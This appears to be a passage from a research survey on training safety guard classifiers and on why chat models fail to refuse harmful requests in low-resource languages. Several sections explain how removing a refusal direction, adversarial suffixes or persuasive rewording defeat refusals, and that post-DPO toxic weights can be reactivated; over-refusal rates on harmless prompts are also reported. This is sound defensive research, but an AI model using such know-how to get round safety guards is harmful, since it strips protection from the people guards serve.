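According to *PSRT* (2025), 2,500 to 5,000 examples are enough, and 40,000 bring no significant gain. Its experiments used GuardReasoner models and examples from GuardReasoner's own training set, so the models had presumably already learned most of what they could from those labels.

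More detail in each label can help more than extra labels. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) reports that F1 for guards on images with text levelled off between half and all of the training data. Training on labels with five grades instead of two raised average F1 from about 68 to about 78, while quadrupling the model's size changed average F1 by less than a point.

### A misplaced threshold

Average F1 doesn't show which kind of error remains. A guard may rank texts in the right order but have its threshold in the wrong place. It then needs only enough labelled examples from its real traffic to choose a better threshold, without further training. A thousand harmless prompts would measure a false positive rate of 1% to within about 0.6 percentage points.

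Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a rough threshold built in. Its strict setting counts "controversial" verdicts as unsafe and its loose setting counts them as safe, with no change to the model. In tests by Yu and colleagues, switching the 4-billion-parameter version from loose to strict raised F1 from 43.84 to 76.32 on their own Chinese test set but lowered it from 61.57 to 43.38 on SafetyPrompts, another Chinese set. The same switch raised F1 on both sets for the 8-billion-parameter version, so the better setting depends on the model as well as the data.

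Training also moves the threshold, even when developers don't intend it to. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) show this in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* with five chat models, whose refusals correspond to a guard's "unsafe" verdicts. When they trained the models only on examples of refusals, all five were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts by the thirtieth training step.

Adding helpful answers to the data largely fixed this. With 30% refusals in the training mixture, the ALLaM model refused 28.1% of harmless prompts and 94.7% of harmful ones. With 5% refusals, it refused 17.7% of harmless prompts and 92.4% of harmful ones. A guard would probably respond similarly to the share of "unsafe" labels in its training data.

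### A gap in coverage

A guard can also fail because its training data never included a certain kind of harm. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, followed a guard at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, through six updates. Each update added examples for one new threat. Here is how successive versions did on requests for help with gambling:

| Version | Threat added in that version | F1 on gambling |
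|---|---|---|
| v0 | none | 52.42 |
| v1 | requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 58.05 |
| v2 | misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 55.46 |
| v3 | misinformation that could cause physical harm | 59.97 |
| v4 | gambling | 98.61 |

Three rounds of examples about other threats changed the score by only a few points. Then 2,740 examples about gambling, half in Chinese and half in English before filtering, nearly closed the gap.

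The score for misinformation about territorial sovereignty rises even more, from 21.56 to 98.98. Llama Guard 3 scores 0.88 on that test and the smaller ShieldGemma scores zero. These low scores are weak evidence about how good those guards are, because their policies presumably don't forbid the content.

In one comparison, neither a larger model nor preference training made up for missing examples. *ReasoningShield* (2025) tested guard models on the reasoning that some chat models write before they answer. The smallest version of GuardReasoner had an average F1 of 78.7, and the largest, with eight times as many parameters, reached 80.6. The smallest version of ReasoningShield scored 87.5. It uses the same base model as the smallest GuardReasoner and a similar sequence of supervised and preference training, but its training data included this kind of reasoning. The comparison comes from ReasoningShield's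 developers, so an independent test would be useful.

Noticing the gap is the harder part. Sangfor often learns of a gap from a customer, such as a bank whose traffic contains gambling requests that the guard let through. Ming and colleagues added an automatic check that turns each conversation into a list of numbers and measures its average distance from the ten nearest training examples. If that distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the same measure within the training data, the system sets the conversation aside. Once it has set aside 30 or more similar conversations, a person decides whether they represent a new harm, a harmless change in what customers ask, or noise.

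### A learned shortcut

More data of the same kind won't remove a shortcut, such as treating the word "fumes" as a sign of danger, because the new examples repeat the same association. Removing the shortcut requires examples that break that association, which the counterfactual pairs in HaloGuard's data are meant to provide.

Sangfor includes such examples in every update. For a new category such as gambling, all the harmless examples are about that topic, for instance discouraging someone from gambling. For a new disguise such as role-play, most of the harmless examples are ordinary requests in the same disguise, so the guard can't treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm.

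Before its role-play update, Sangfor's guard caught 97.38% of harmful role-play prompts but flagged 66.87% of harmless ones. It seems to have learned a shortcut, treating role-play itself as a sign of harm, but a misplaced threshold could produce the same two rates. AUROC on role-play prompts alone would help distinguish these explanations. If it were high, a different threshold would have been enough; otherwise, the scores were wrong and the guard needed new examples. Ming and colleagues report only F1 and the two rates, so either is possible.

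Training only on examples that the guard gets wrong or is unsure about can reduce one kind of error but increase the opposite kind. For role-play, these examples were mostly harmless prompts, and training on them alone lowered the false positive rate to 3.11% but cut recall to 89.37%. Adding some easy examples, with more from the label that the guard already handled well, returned recall to 97.70% and lowered the false positive rate further, to 1.71%.

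### What DPO rewards

None of these three remedies requires a preference pair. Even so, some developers follow supervised training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one. Liu and colleagues, the DT-Guard team, write the loss for one pair as

−log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺|x) / p_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( p(y⁻|x) / p_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

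Here x is the text to judge, y⁺ is the preferred output and y⁻ is the rejected one. The model in training gives an output the probability p, and the reference model, a frozen copy from before DPO began, gives it the probability p_ref. The first logarithm measures how much more probable the preferred output has become since DPO began, and the second does the same for the rejected output. Subtracting the second from the first gives a margin, which is positive if training has favoured the preferred output.

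The number β scales this margin, and σ is the sigmoid function. Before training changes any probabilities, the margin is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If the preferred output then doubles in probability and the rejected one halves, the margin becomes log 2 + log 2 = 1.386, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626. The loss would fall by the same amount whether the preferred output's probability rose from 0.3 to 0.6 or from 0.001 to 0.002.

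### When a pair is only a label

Many guards write a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". The comparison below is an original derivation for that case, not a published result.

Write z for the logit of the correct word minus the logit of the wrong one. The difference between the two words' log-probabilities is also z, because their shared constant cancels. The whole bracket in the DPO loss then reduces to z − z_ref, where z_ref is the same difference in the reference model. The two losses become

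supervised: −log σ(z)

DPO: −log σ(β(z − z_ref))

Differentiating them shows how strongly each loss pushes z upwards. For supervised training the push is 1 − σ(z), which is 1 minus the probability of the correct word. For DPO it is β(1 − σ(β(z − z_ref))). Take β = 0.1 and two examples, one that the model gets badly wrong and one that it gets narrowly right. Then let z rise by 4.6 on both:

| | Badly wrong | Narrowly right |
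|---|---|---|
| p(correct) at the start | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Supervised push | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| DPO push | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| p(correct) after the rise | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Supervised push | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| DPO push | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The smaller size of the DPO numbers doesn't matter much, because a developer can raise the learning rate. How each method divides its updates between the two examples matters more. Supervised training starts with an update more than twice as large for the badly wrong example, and it almost stops updating on an example once the model gets it right. DPO updates equally on both throughout, even when the model reliably gets one right and is still at about 50% on the other.

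If there are only two possible verdicts, a preference pair adds no information to a label, because "prefer *safe* to *unsafe* for this text" means the same as the label "safe". With β = 1 and an undecided reference model (z_ref = 0), the preference loss and the label loss are identical.

A preference pair adds information mainly when the outputs contain reasoning. Given a question about cleaning products, a guard model might reason in one output that the user wants to know what to avoid and conclude "safe", and in another that the user is asking about toxic gas and conclude "unsafe". A "safe" label corrects only the second conclusion, while training on the pair also makes the reasoning behind it less likely.

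Even preference pairs give only rough guidance. Developers usually choose the preferred output by its verdict, so poor reasoning still counts as good if the verdict is correct. DPO also adjusts the whole output and doesn't identify which sentence was wrong.

### DT-Guard's three rollouts

Liu and colleagues use preference pairs for only some of their training examples. After a first stage of supervised training, DT-Guard produces three outputs, or rollouts, for each example. The number of correct verdicts decides what happens to that example:

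| Correct verdicts | The team's interpretation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | The model has mastered it | Skip it |
| 1 or 2 of 3 | The model can reach the right answer, but not reliably | DPO, with correct rollouts preferred to incorrect ones |
| 0 of 3 | The model doesn't know how to reach the right answer | More supervised training, with the reasoning written out |

The team argues that DPO is a poor fit for the last group because there is no correct rollout to prefer. However, the dataset already contains correct answers with reasoning by GLM-5.1, which could serve as the preferred outputs.

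Average F1 across prompts and responses was 0.860 after the first stage. Supervised correction of the examples with no correct rollout raised it to 0.864, and DPO then raised it to 0.878. Scores on individual sets of prompts moved much further:

| Test set | First stage | After supervised correction | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry-Bench | 0.702 | 0.818 | 0.846 |
| S-Eval | 0.842 | 0.901 | 0.943 |
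| XSTest | 0.936 | 0.867 | 0.929 |
| ToxicChat | 0.723 | 0.660 | 0.697 |

Sorry-Bench consists of requests that a model ought to refuse, while XSTest includes many harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The supervised step raised the Sorry-Bench score and lowered the XSTest score, which suggests it mostly made the guard more likely to answer "unsafe". DPO recovered nearly all of the loss on XSTest and also improved the Sorry-Bench score. Moving the threshold back would have raised the XSTest score but lowered the Sorry-Bench score, so DPO seems to have made the guard better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, rather than only shifting its threshold.

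It is less clear that DPO deserves the credit, or that the three groups are what the team takes them for. If a model has a fixed chance of getting an example right on each attempt, three rollouts sort it like this:

| Chance of a correct verdict | 0 of 3 | 1 or 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 14% | under 1% |
| 20% | 51% | 48% | 1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 1% | 48% | 51% |

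A model that is right 20% of the time on an example fails all three rollouts 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). About half of such examples would therefore go to supervised correction because the model seems unable to solve them, and most of the rest would go to DPO. With 16 rollouts instead of three, the model would fail every rollout on only 3% of them.

The middle group has a different problem, because a model that guesses between two verdicts will fall into it 75% of the time. One correct rollout in three is therefore weak evidence that the model has worked out the answer. Rollouts record only what a model does, and its hidden states may support a different conclusion.

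The paper's variants don't show that each group of examples needs its own training method, because none of them swaps the methods. A swap could mean supervised training on the examples with mixed results, for as many steps as DPO took, or DPO with GLM-5.1's answers on the examples that failed every time. Instead, each variant adds a stage to the one before, so some of the 1.4-point gain from DPO may have come from extra training on difficult examples, regardless of the loss function used.

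Sangfor's pipeline makes a similar choice for each threat as a whole. If F1 on the new threat is below 90 after supervised training, the system generates new data. If F1 is between 90 and 95, or the guard has clearly worsened on an earlier threat, the system uses reinforcement learning. The guard then produces several outputs per prompt, and each receives a reward based mainly on whether its label is correct. This raised F1 on role-play from 93.46 to 98.44, but F1 fell from 73.19 to 68.67 on mathematical notation, a disguise the guard had not yet trained on.

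DPO doesn't always make a model better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Among the Arabic chat models that Zbib and colleagues studied, it lowered refusals of both kinds of prompt in three models and raised both in a fourth. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 18.6% to 13.7% and refusals of harmful ones fell from 92.4% to 89.5%. In Llama, the fourth model, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 22.0% to 31.3% and refusals of harmful ones rose from 92.8% to 96.2%. A shift in the refusal threshold alone could produce changes like these.

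### GuardReasoner's smaller gain

GuardReasoner uses DPO in much the same way, on examples where several outputs for the same text include both right and wrong verdicts. To find more of these, Liu, Gao and colleagues also collected outputs from three extra models that they had trained on different parts of the data. Examples with more wrong outputs get slightly more weight, within a range of 0.8 to 1.2. Average F1 over three tasks (judging prompts, judging responses and recognising refusals) was:

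| Training | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from WildGuard | 74.32 | 73.61 | 78.89 |
| Labels from four datasets | 74.71 | 72.74 | 67.48 |
| The same four, with reasoning | 81.01 | 81.94 | 83.34 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 81.98 | 82.61 | 84.04 |

Adding written reasoning to the mixed labels raised scores by 6 to 16 points, while DPO added 0.7 to 1.0. The preference pairs used for DPO contained reasoning, so they could add information that the labels lacked, but the gain was small. Part of that gain may come from the supervised loss, which the team kept running during DPO, with a weight of 2, to stop the model from collapsing.

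Mixing in labels from three more datasets lowered the largest model's score by 11 points. The paper calls the results with and without these labels comparable, which is fair only for the smaller models. Most of the loss was in recognising refusals, where F1 fell from 87.65 to 56.57, possibly because the other datasets don't label refusals the way WildGuard does. A gain of less than a point is hard to trust when the same table contains swings this large and there are no repeated runs to show the usual variation.

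With reasoning, the largest model generates on average 260 tokens per query instead of 17 and takes about two and a half times as long. DT-Guard avoids this by using reasoning in training but generating only labels in operation.

### CHILLGuard's preferences train a different model

In CHILLGuard, Yu and colleagues apply preference training to a second language model, not to the classifier. The second model rewrites prompts to make them harder to classify, and the classifier then learns from the results by ordinary supervised training.

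The rewriter first produces four versions of each prompt, and a classifier trains on these together with the original data. The team then checks which rewritten prompts this classifier gets wrong. The rewriter also rates each one for quality from 1 to 5. A well-written prompt that fools the classifier becomes the preferred output, and one that the classifier gets right becomes the rejected output. After training on such pairs, the rewriter produces a fresh set, and a new classifier trains from scratch on the original data and the fresh set. F1 on the team's own test set was:

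| Rewritten prompts in the classifier's data | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.80 | 79.89 | 78.87 |
| From the original rewriter | 77.43 | 85.46 | 84.42 |
| From a rewriter trained with standard DPO | 72.57 | 88.45 | 88.85 |
| From a rewriter trained with the team's version of DPO | 82.72 | 89.43 | 89.77 |

The second row shows how much the rewritten prompts help before any preference training, and the last two show the effect of adding preferences. For the largest model, preference training adds 4.4 points with standard DPO and 5.4 with the team's version, which changes β during training according to how well the rewriter already separates the pairs. For the smallest model, standard DPO made the classifier worse. The gains are larger than GuardReasoner's, but they come from better labelled examples, so in effect the pairs help to find gaps in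 coverage.

The method can train the rewriter to produce mislabelled prompts. For example, the rewriter might turn a request for help poisoning a flatmate into an innocent question about ventilation, while the record keeps the label "unsafe". If the classifier correctly classifies the new prompt as "safe", the procedure counts this as a mistake and trains the rewriter to produce more prompts like it. The quality rating might catch some of these cases, but the rewriter itself produces that rating.

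### Labels and preferences in one loss

Preference pairs can also compare two texts instead of two verdicts. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used such comparisons to train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful replies. The paper used these scores to limit how harmful a chat model's replies could become while other training made them more helpful. The cost model wasn't a guard for use in a product.

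People judged two replies to the same prompt. They said which was more harmful, and also whether each was harmful at all. Write C for the cost, and s for a label that is +1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a harmless one. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(C(worse) − C(milder)) − log σ(s(worse) × C(worse)) − log σ(s(milder) × C(milder))

The first term is the preference loss, and the other two are ordinary supervised losses. If both replies are harmful and have costs of 2.0 and 0.5, the terms are 0.201, 0.127 and 0.474. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged, because it depends only on the difference between them. Preferences alone would therefore rank replies but wouldn't determine where harm begins. The labels set that boundary at zero by pushing the costs of harmful replies above it and those of harmless replies below it.

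A preference pair contains information that two yes-or-no labels lack. Suppose one reply explains roughly why two cleaning products react, and another gives quantities and a method for filling a flatmate's room with the gas. A labeller following a strict policy might mark both "unsafe", and only the preference pair would record that the second is worse.

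## When harmful content gets through, did the model fail to recognise it or fail to act on it?

Suppose a chat model refuses, in English, to explain how to poison a flatmate with household fumes, but answers the same request in Amharic. The model may be unable to tell the Amharic request from a harmless one. Or its hidden states may separate the two, as they do in English, without triggering a refusal. The user sees the same answer in both cases, so counting refusals can't distinguish these explanations. Sampling more outputs, as DT-Guard does when it sorts training examples by their three rollouts, can't either.

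An error is a representation failure if the model's hidden states don't separate harmful from harmless content in a usable way, and an action failure if they do. The action is a refusal in a chat model and a verdict in a guard model.

Here are some invented scores. Suppose that a measurement of the hidden states gives each prompt a harmfulness score, and that the model refuses whenever the score is above 5. (A real chat model has no explicit threshold of this kind, but the simplification does no harm here.)

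| | Scores of harmful prompts | Scores of harmless prompts | AUROC | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 |
| Language A | 2.5, 3.6, 4.2, 4.8 | 0.4, 1.2, 2.0, 3.0 | 0.94 | 0 of 4 |
| Language B | 1.0, 2.2, 3.1, 4.0 | 0.8, 2.4, 3.2, 3.9 | 0.50 | 0 of 4 |

The model refuses nothing in either language A or language B. In A, this is an action failure, because the harmful prompt still scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, but the scores have fallen below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 3.3 would catch three of the four harmful prompts without a false alarm. In B, the same threshold would catch one harmful prompt and flag one harmless one, so the model has a representation failure there.

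These labels fit groups of prompts better than single prompts. Even in A, the harmful prompt at 2.5 scores lower than the harmless one at 3.0, so the hidden states contribute to the failure on that prompt. Researchers also haven't agreed on the AUROC at which a representation becomes "usable".

### Three tests

The simplest test is to use a probe to score how harmful a prompt is from the model's hidden states, without looking at its answer. If the scores separate harmful from harmless prompts in a language where the model rarely refuses, the hidden states contain information about harmfulness. This doesn't prove that the model uses that information, and a probe can succeed for the wrong reasons.

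A stronger test is to change the signal and see how the model's behaviour changes. Removing the signal should make refusals rarer, and adding it should bring them back. Researchers also have to check harmless prompts, such as a question about limescale, because a model may refuse those too if the signal is added strongly enough.

The number of labelled examples needed to restore correct behaviour also helps distinguish a failure to recognise harm from a failure to act on it. A few dozen Amharic prompts could hardly teach a model what harm looks like in Amharic, so if they are enough to restore correct behaviour, the model probably had most of the necessary knowledge already.

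### Refusals in 23 languages

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) applied all three tests to three chat models. They sorted 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The ten high-resource languages each make up more than 1% of it, and the six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each make up less than 0.1%. The test set has 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language, translated from English with Google Translate. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each reply was a refusal.

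| Harmful prompts refused | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

The figures probably overstate how much usable help got through, because the judge was instructed to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals, and these models may produce many of them. On a four-option multiple-choice exam, where guessing gives 25%, Qwen scored between 26% and 28% in the four low-resource languages that the exam covers, though the exam format may partly explain the low scores.

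To look inside the models, Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction. They took the hidden state at the final token of each prompt, at one layer, and averaged it separately over harmful prompts (μ_H) and harmless prompts (μ_N). The direction v and the harmfulness score s of a prompt x are

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

s(x) = h(x) · v

Here h(x) is the prompt's hidden state, and the double bars mean length, so v has length 1. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, with μ_H = (4, 3) and μ_N = (1, −1). The difference μ_H − μ_N is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with the hidden state (2, 1) then scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0.

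The team computed v from only the ten high-resource languages, so no Swahili or Khmer data went into it. To choose the layer, they removed the direction at each layer in turn by subtracting s(x) × v from the hidden state, which sets the score to zero. In the middle layers, this cut the refusal rate for harmful prompts in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models. The direction therefore affects refusal, at least in languages where the models normally refuse.

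The same direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other languages. AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages, and even the lowest values were far above chance. Several combinations of model and language had a high AUROC but a low refusal rate, as in language A.

In all three models, harmful prompts in low-resource languages also scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages. When Aziz and colleagues added multiples of v to the hidden states, the models refused more of the harmful low-resource prompts, but refusals peaked at a larger multiple than in high-resource languages, and the models still answered some prompts.

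A downward shift in scores can't be the full explanation, though, because it would also reduce refusals of harmless prompts. Those refusals rose from about 1% in high-resource languages to about 10% in low-resource ones. Yoruba accounts for a good part of the increase, but the low-resource average is still 6.5% without it. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals there did not usefully distinguish between the two.

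### Recalibration with 32 examples per class

Aziz and colleagues next tried using the direction as a classifier, with a separate threshold for each low-resource language. Just one or two examples of each class often improved F1. Keeping the direction and moving the threshold usually worked better than computing a new direction from so few examples. A random direction, with its threshold set on the same examples, did worse than directions learned from high-resource languages. The examples evidently helped the classifier use information already in the hidden states.

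To restore refusals, the team built a "latent gate", a small classifier that takes as input ten numbers from the hidden state, based on the harmfulness directions of the ten high-resource languages. If the gate classifies a prompt as harmful, the method adds λv to the hidden state. Otherwise it removes the direction. The strength λ is the upper quartile of harmful high-resource scores minus the lower quartile of harmless ones.

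For the invented English scores, those quartiles are 8.25 and 1.75, so λ is 6.5. A harmful prompt in language A with a score of 3.6 rises to 10.1, and the model refuses. A harmless prompt with a score of 2.0 would rise to 8.5 and the model would refuse it too, so the method needs a gate.

The measure of success is selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, in percentage points. Aziz and colleagues compared their method with CAST and AdaSteer, two earlier ways of adjusting hidden states according to the prompt. Averaged over three models and six low-resource languages, the results were:

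| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| AdaSteer, with 32 examples per class | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
| CAST, with 32 examples per class | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| Latent gate, high-resource data only | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| Latent gate, with 32 examples per class | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

The gate's score of 54.5 is more fairly compared with the unmodified models' 34.0 than with AdaSteer's 6.8, because neither baseline did better than leaving the models alone. The matched training data also lowered AdaSteer's score, which averaged about 29 with its own released data.

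The 32 low-resource examples per class mattered most for Llama. The gate lowered Llama's selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0 without them, but raised it to 41.5 with them. For Qwen, the gate raised selectivity from 15.3 to 38.6 without the examples, and including them added only another 3.8 points. Gemma showed the same pattern at higher selectivity.

The team adds the 64 examples to the 4,000 high-resource prompts that train the gate, so the examples can change its weights as well as its threshold. "Recalibration" is therefore a slight understatement, though 64 of 4,064 prompts can't teach the gate very much about a new language.

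To check whether the gate was recognising quirks of machine translation, Aziz and colleagues also tested the method on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers wrote or edited. The method raised Qwen's refusals from 6.0% to 68.1% and Gemma's from 14.9% to 88.7%, so translation quirks are an unlikely explanation. However, these figures cover only harmful prompts, and a model that refused everything would have scored higher.

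### The prompts that still got through

Even with the gate and the 32 examples, a third of harmful low-resource prompts didn't get a refusal. Aziz and colleagues divided them according to what the gate had decided:

| Model | Harmful prompts not refused | Gate classified the prompt as harmless | Gate classified it as harmful, but the model still didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 315 of 3,432 | 93.7% | 6.3% |
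| Qwen | 1,281 of 3,432 | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| Llama | 1,786 of 3,432 | 49.7% | 50.3% |

Gemma's remaining failures are nearly all classifier errors. The missed prompts tend to lie close to the gate's threshold, and Aziz and colleagues suggest that better calibration would catch most of them. That may be right, but the gate had already been given 64 examples in each language. Some of the missed prompts may overlap with harmless ones in the hidden states, in which case no threshold would separate them.

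Qwen's failures are harder to explain. In Amharic, the gate correctly classified 83.6% of harmful prompts, and the method pushed each of them along the direction that triggers refusal elsewhere. Yet more than half of all the harmful Amharic prompts were correctly classified and still didn't get a refusal. The direction may affect Qwen's output less in Amharic than in English. Many of the replies may also have been gibberish, which the judge would count as non-refusals. With Llama, failures to recognise harmful prompts and failures to refuse them once recognised were almost equally common.

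The paper's title therefore overstates its results. The paper concludes only that a complete absence of information about harmfulness can't explain many of the failures.

### The case for weaker representations

The older explanation for why more harmful requests get through in some languages is that models represent harm less clearly in languages they know less well. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied chat models in 14 languages and found that the direction that triggers refusal was nearly parallel across languages. Removing the English direction made the models comply with harmful requests in all the others. If languages share the refusal mechanism, it can't explain why models refuse less reliably in some of them. Wang and colleagues found that the models separated harmful from harmless prompts less cleanly outside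 English.

In *The Hidden Space of Safety*, Verma and Bharadwaj (2025) compared models' internal representations before and after alignment training, and raised similar concerns about methods that focus on English. Aziz and colleagues read both papers as attributing failures to weak understanding of the text, which makes the representations of harmful and harmless prompts overlap. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* likewise attributes failures in low-resource languages to insufficient separation between these representations.

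Aziz and colleagues reply that this account is incomplete. They accept that separation may be too weak in some cases, but they found that in some languages the model answered harmful prompts even though these scored clearly higher than harmless ones.

The two sides also measure different things. Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score, which is the average of (b − a) / max(a, b) over all prompts. Here a is a prompt's average distance from other prompts of its own class, and b is its average distance from prompts of the other class. A higher score means tighter and better-separated groups.

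The silhouette score reflects every difference between hidden states, including those unrelated to harm. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, one for harm and one for topic. Two harmful prompts are at (1, 0) and (1, 10), and two harmless ones are at (0, 0) and (0, 10). The harm number separates the classes perfectly, so its AUROC is 1. But each prompt is 10 away from the other prompt in its class and only about 5.5 away, on average, from the prompts in the opposite class. The silhouette score is therefore about −0.45, which makes the classes look badly mixed.

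The published silhouette scores for Llama-3.1-8B were 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. By this measure, Llama separates harmful prompts better in Yoruba than in German, yet it complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba prompts sit close together, which raises the score. That's reasonable, but it means the silhouette score is a poor guide to whether a model will refuse.

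A newer study gives each side something. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one larger Qwen model:

| Language | Harmful prompts answered | Silhouette score | Answered after adding the English refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

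Here weak separation does go with weak refusal, as Wang and colleagues would expect. Adding the English direction then stopped more than half of the harmful answers in Bashkir and Tajik, which looks like a failure to act. But this intervention pushes the model towards refusing any prompt, and the results don't include harmless ones. They therefore show that the model can refuse in Bashkir, but not whether it can tell which prompts to refuse.

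Ivanova also measured separation at layer 30, the best layer for English. The Bashkir refusal direction most resembled the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik one did so at around layers 20 to 25. A researcher who checks only one layer could miss a signal that appears in another and wrongly conclude that there is none. The signal's location also varies between models. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found signals of harm mostly in the late layers of three models, while Aziz and colleagues got their results from middle layers.

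A model's representation of harmfulness can be weaker in one language than in another and still be usable. For example, a model could rank prompts with an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.88 in Khmer. The Khmer representation would be weaker, as Wang and colleagues argue, but still good enough to prevent most of the errors if the model acted on it.

### Harmfulness and refusal in different places

If recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, researchers should be able to find them separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for both in two Llama models and one Qwen model in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. A chat model receives the user's request inside a template, which adds a few special tokens after the last word. The researchers compared the model's hidden state at the last token of the request with its hidden state at the last token of the template.

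They averaged the hidden states of harmful prompts that the model refused and of harmless prompts that it answered. Then they checked which average the model's mistakes resembled more:

| Mistake | At the end of the request | At the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, answered | Closer to harmful prompts | Closer to answered prompts |
| Harmless prompt, refused | Closer to harmless prompts | Closer to refused prompts |

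The hidden state at the end of the request mostly reflected whether the prompt was harmful, and a few tokens later it mostly reflected what the model was about to do. Deleting the template tokens also weakened refusal. In Llama 3, the refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 96.0% to 58.9%.

This pattern could still be a coincidence of geometry, so Zhao and colleagues looked for an intervention in which the harmfulness and refusal directions would have opposite effects. Ordinarily, adding either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request. The team therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't.

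Suppose a model is asked whether a request about descaling a kettle is harmful, and the correct answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction should change the answer to "Certainly", because the request seems more harmful. Adding the refusal direction should leave the answer at "No", which is also how a refusal begins. Qwen2 responded to requests of this kind as predicted, and the other models gave similar results. This is the best evidence that the two directions have different functions, and it comes from changing the model's behaviour rather than only reading its hidden states.

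Jailbreaks also differ in which failure they cause. Adversarial suffixes (strings of tokens that an algorithm tunes to get a request answered) and jailbreak templates generally suppressed the refusal signal, but the harmfulness score often stayed high, which suggests the model recognised the harm and failed to act on it. Persuasive rewording sometimes turned the harmfulness score negative, meaning the model represented the prompt as harmless, which is closer to a failure of recognition.

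Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that flags a prompt when the chat model's internal representation of it has a harmfulness score above zero. Among plainly worded harmful requests that the chat model had answered, it flagged 93.9% for Llama 2, which suggests that Llama 2 usually recognised the harm but failed to act on it. It flagged only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. Some of the requests it missed may be cases where the model failed to recognise the harm, but the zero cut-off could also be in the wrong place.

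*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (Liu, He and colleagues) reports a similar mismatch in seven models with up to 72 billion parameters. Small probes detected harmful prompts before the model began to reply, even when it went on to comply. Their best accuracy was 99%.

These findings make the work of Aziz and colleagues harder to interpret. Aziz and colleagues took hidden states at the final token of the prompt, which in a chat model normally belongs to the template, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal. The "harmfulness direction" may therefore be partly a refusal direction, and the low scores in Swahili or Khmer may reflect a refusal that began to form but stayed too weak. The high AUROC would still rule out a model that can't tell the prompts apart, but it would be less clear where the process fails between recognition and refusal.

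Describing refusal as a single direction in a model's activations is a simplification. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* studied how safety training changed Llama 3 8B and found one dominant direction that governs refusal, along with several smaller ones.

### What preference training leaves behind

For a model to recognise harmful content but fail to act on it, its internal representation of the harm must persist even when the corresponding behaviour does not. Several studies of toxic language suggest that training can cause this by changing what a model writes while leaving most of its internal mechanisms intact.

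In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, a small and very old language model. They trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then used it to find weights in the model that promote insults and swear words. Next they trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Its average toxicity score on difficult prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

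DPO had barely changed the toxic weights. The cosine similarity between parameters before and after training was above 0.99 throughout the model, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Many tiny changes in other layers had combined to shift the hidden states away from the region that activates the toxic weights. Lee and colleagues could reactivate those weights and make the model toxic again.

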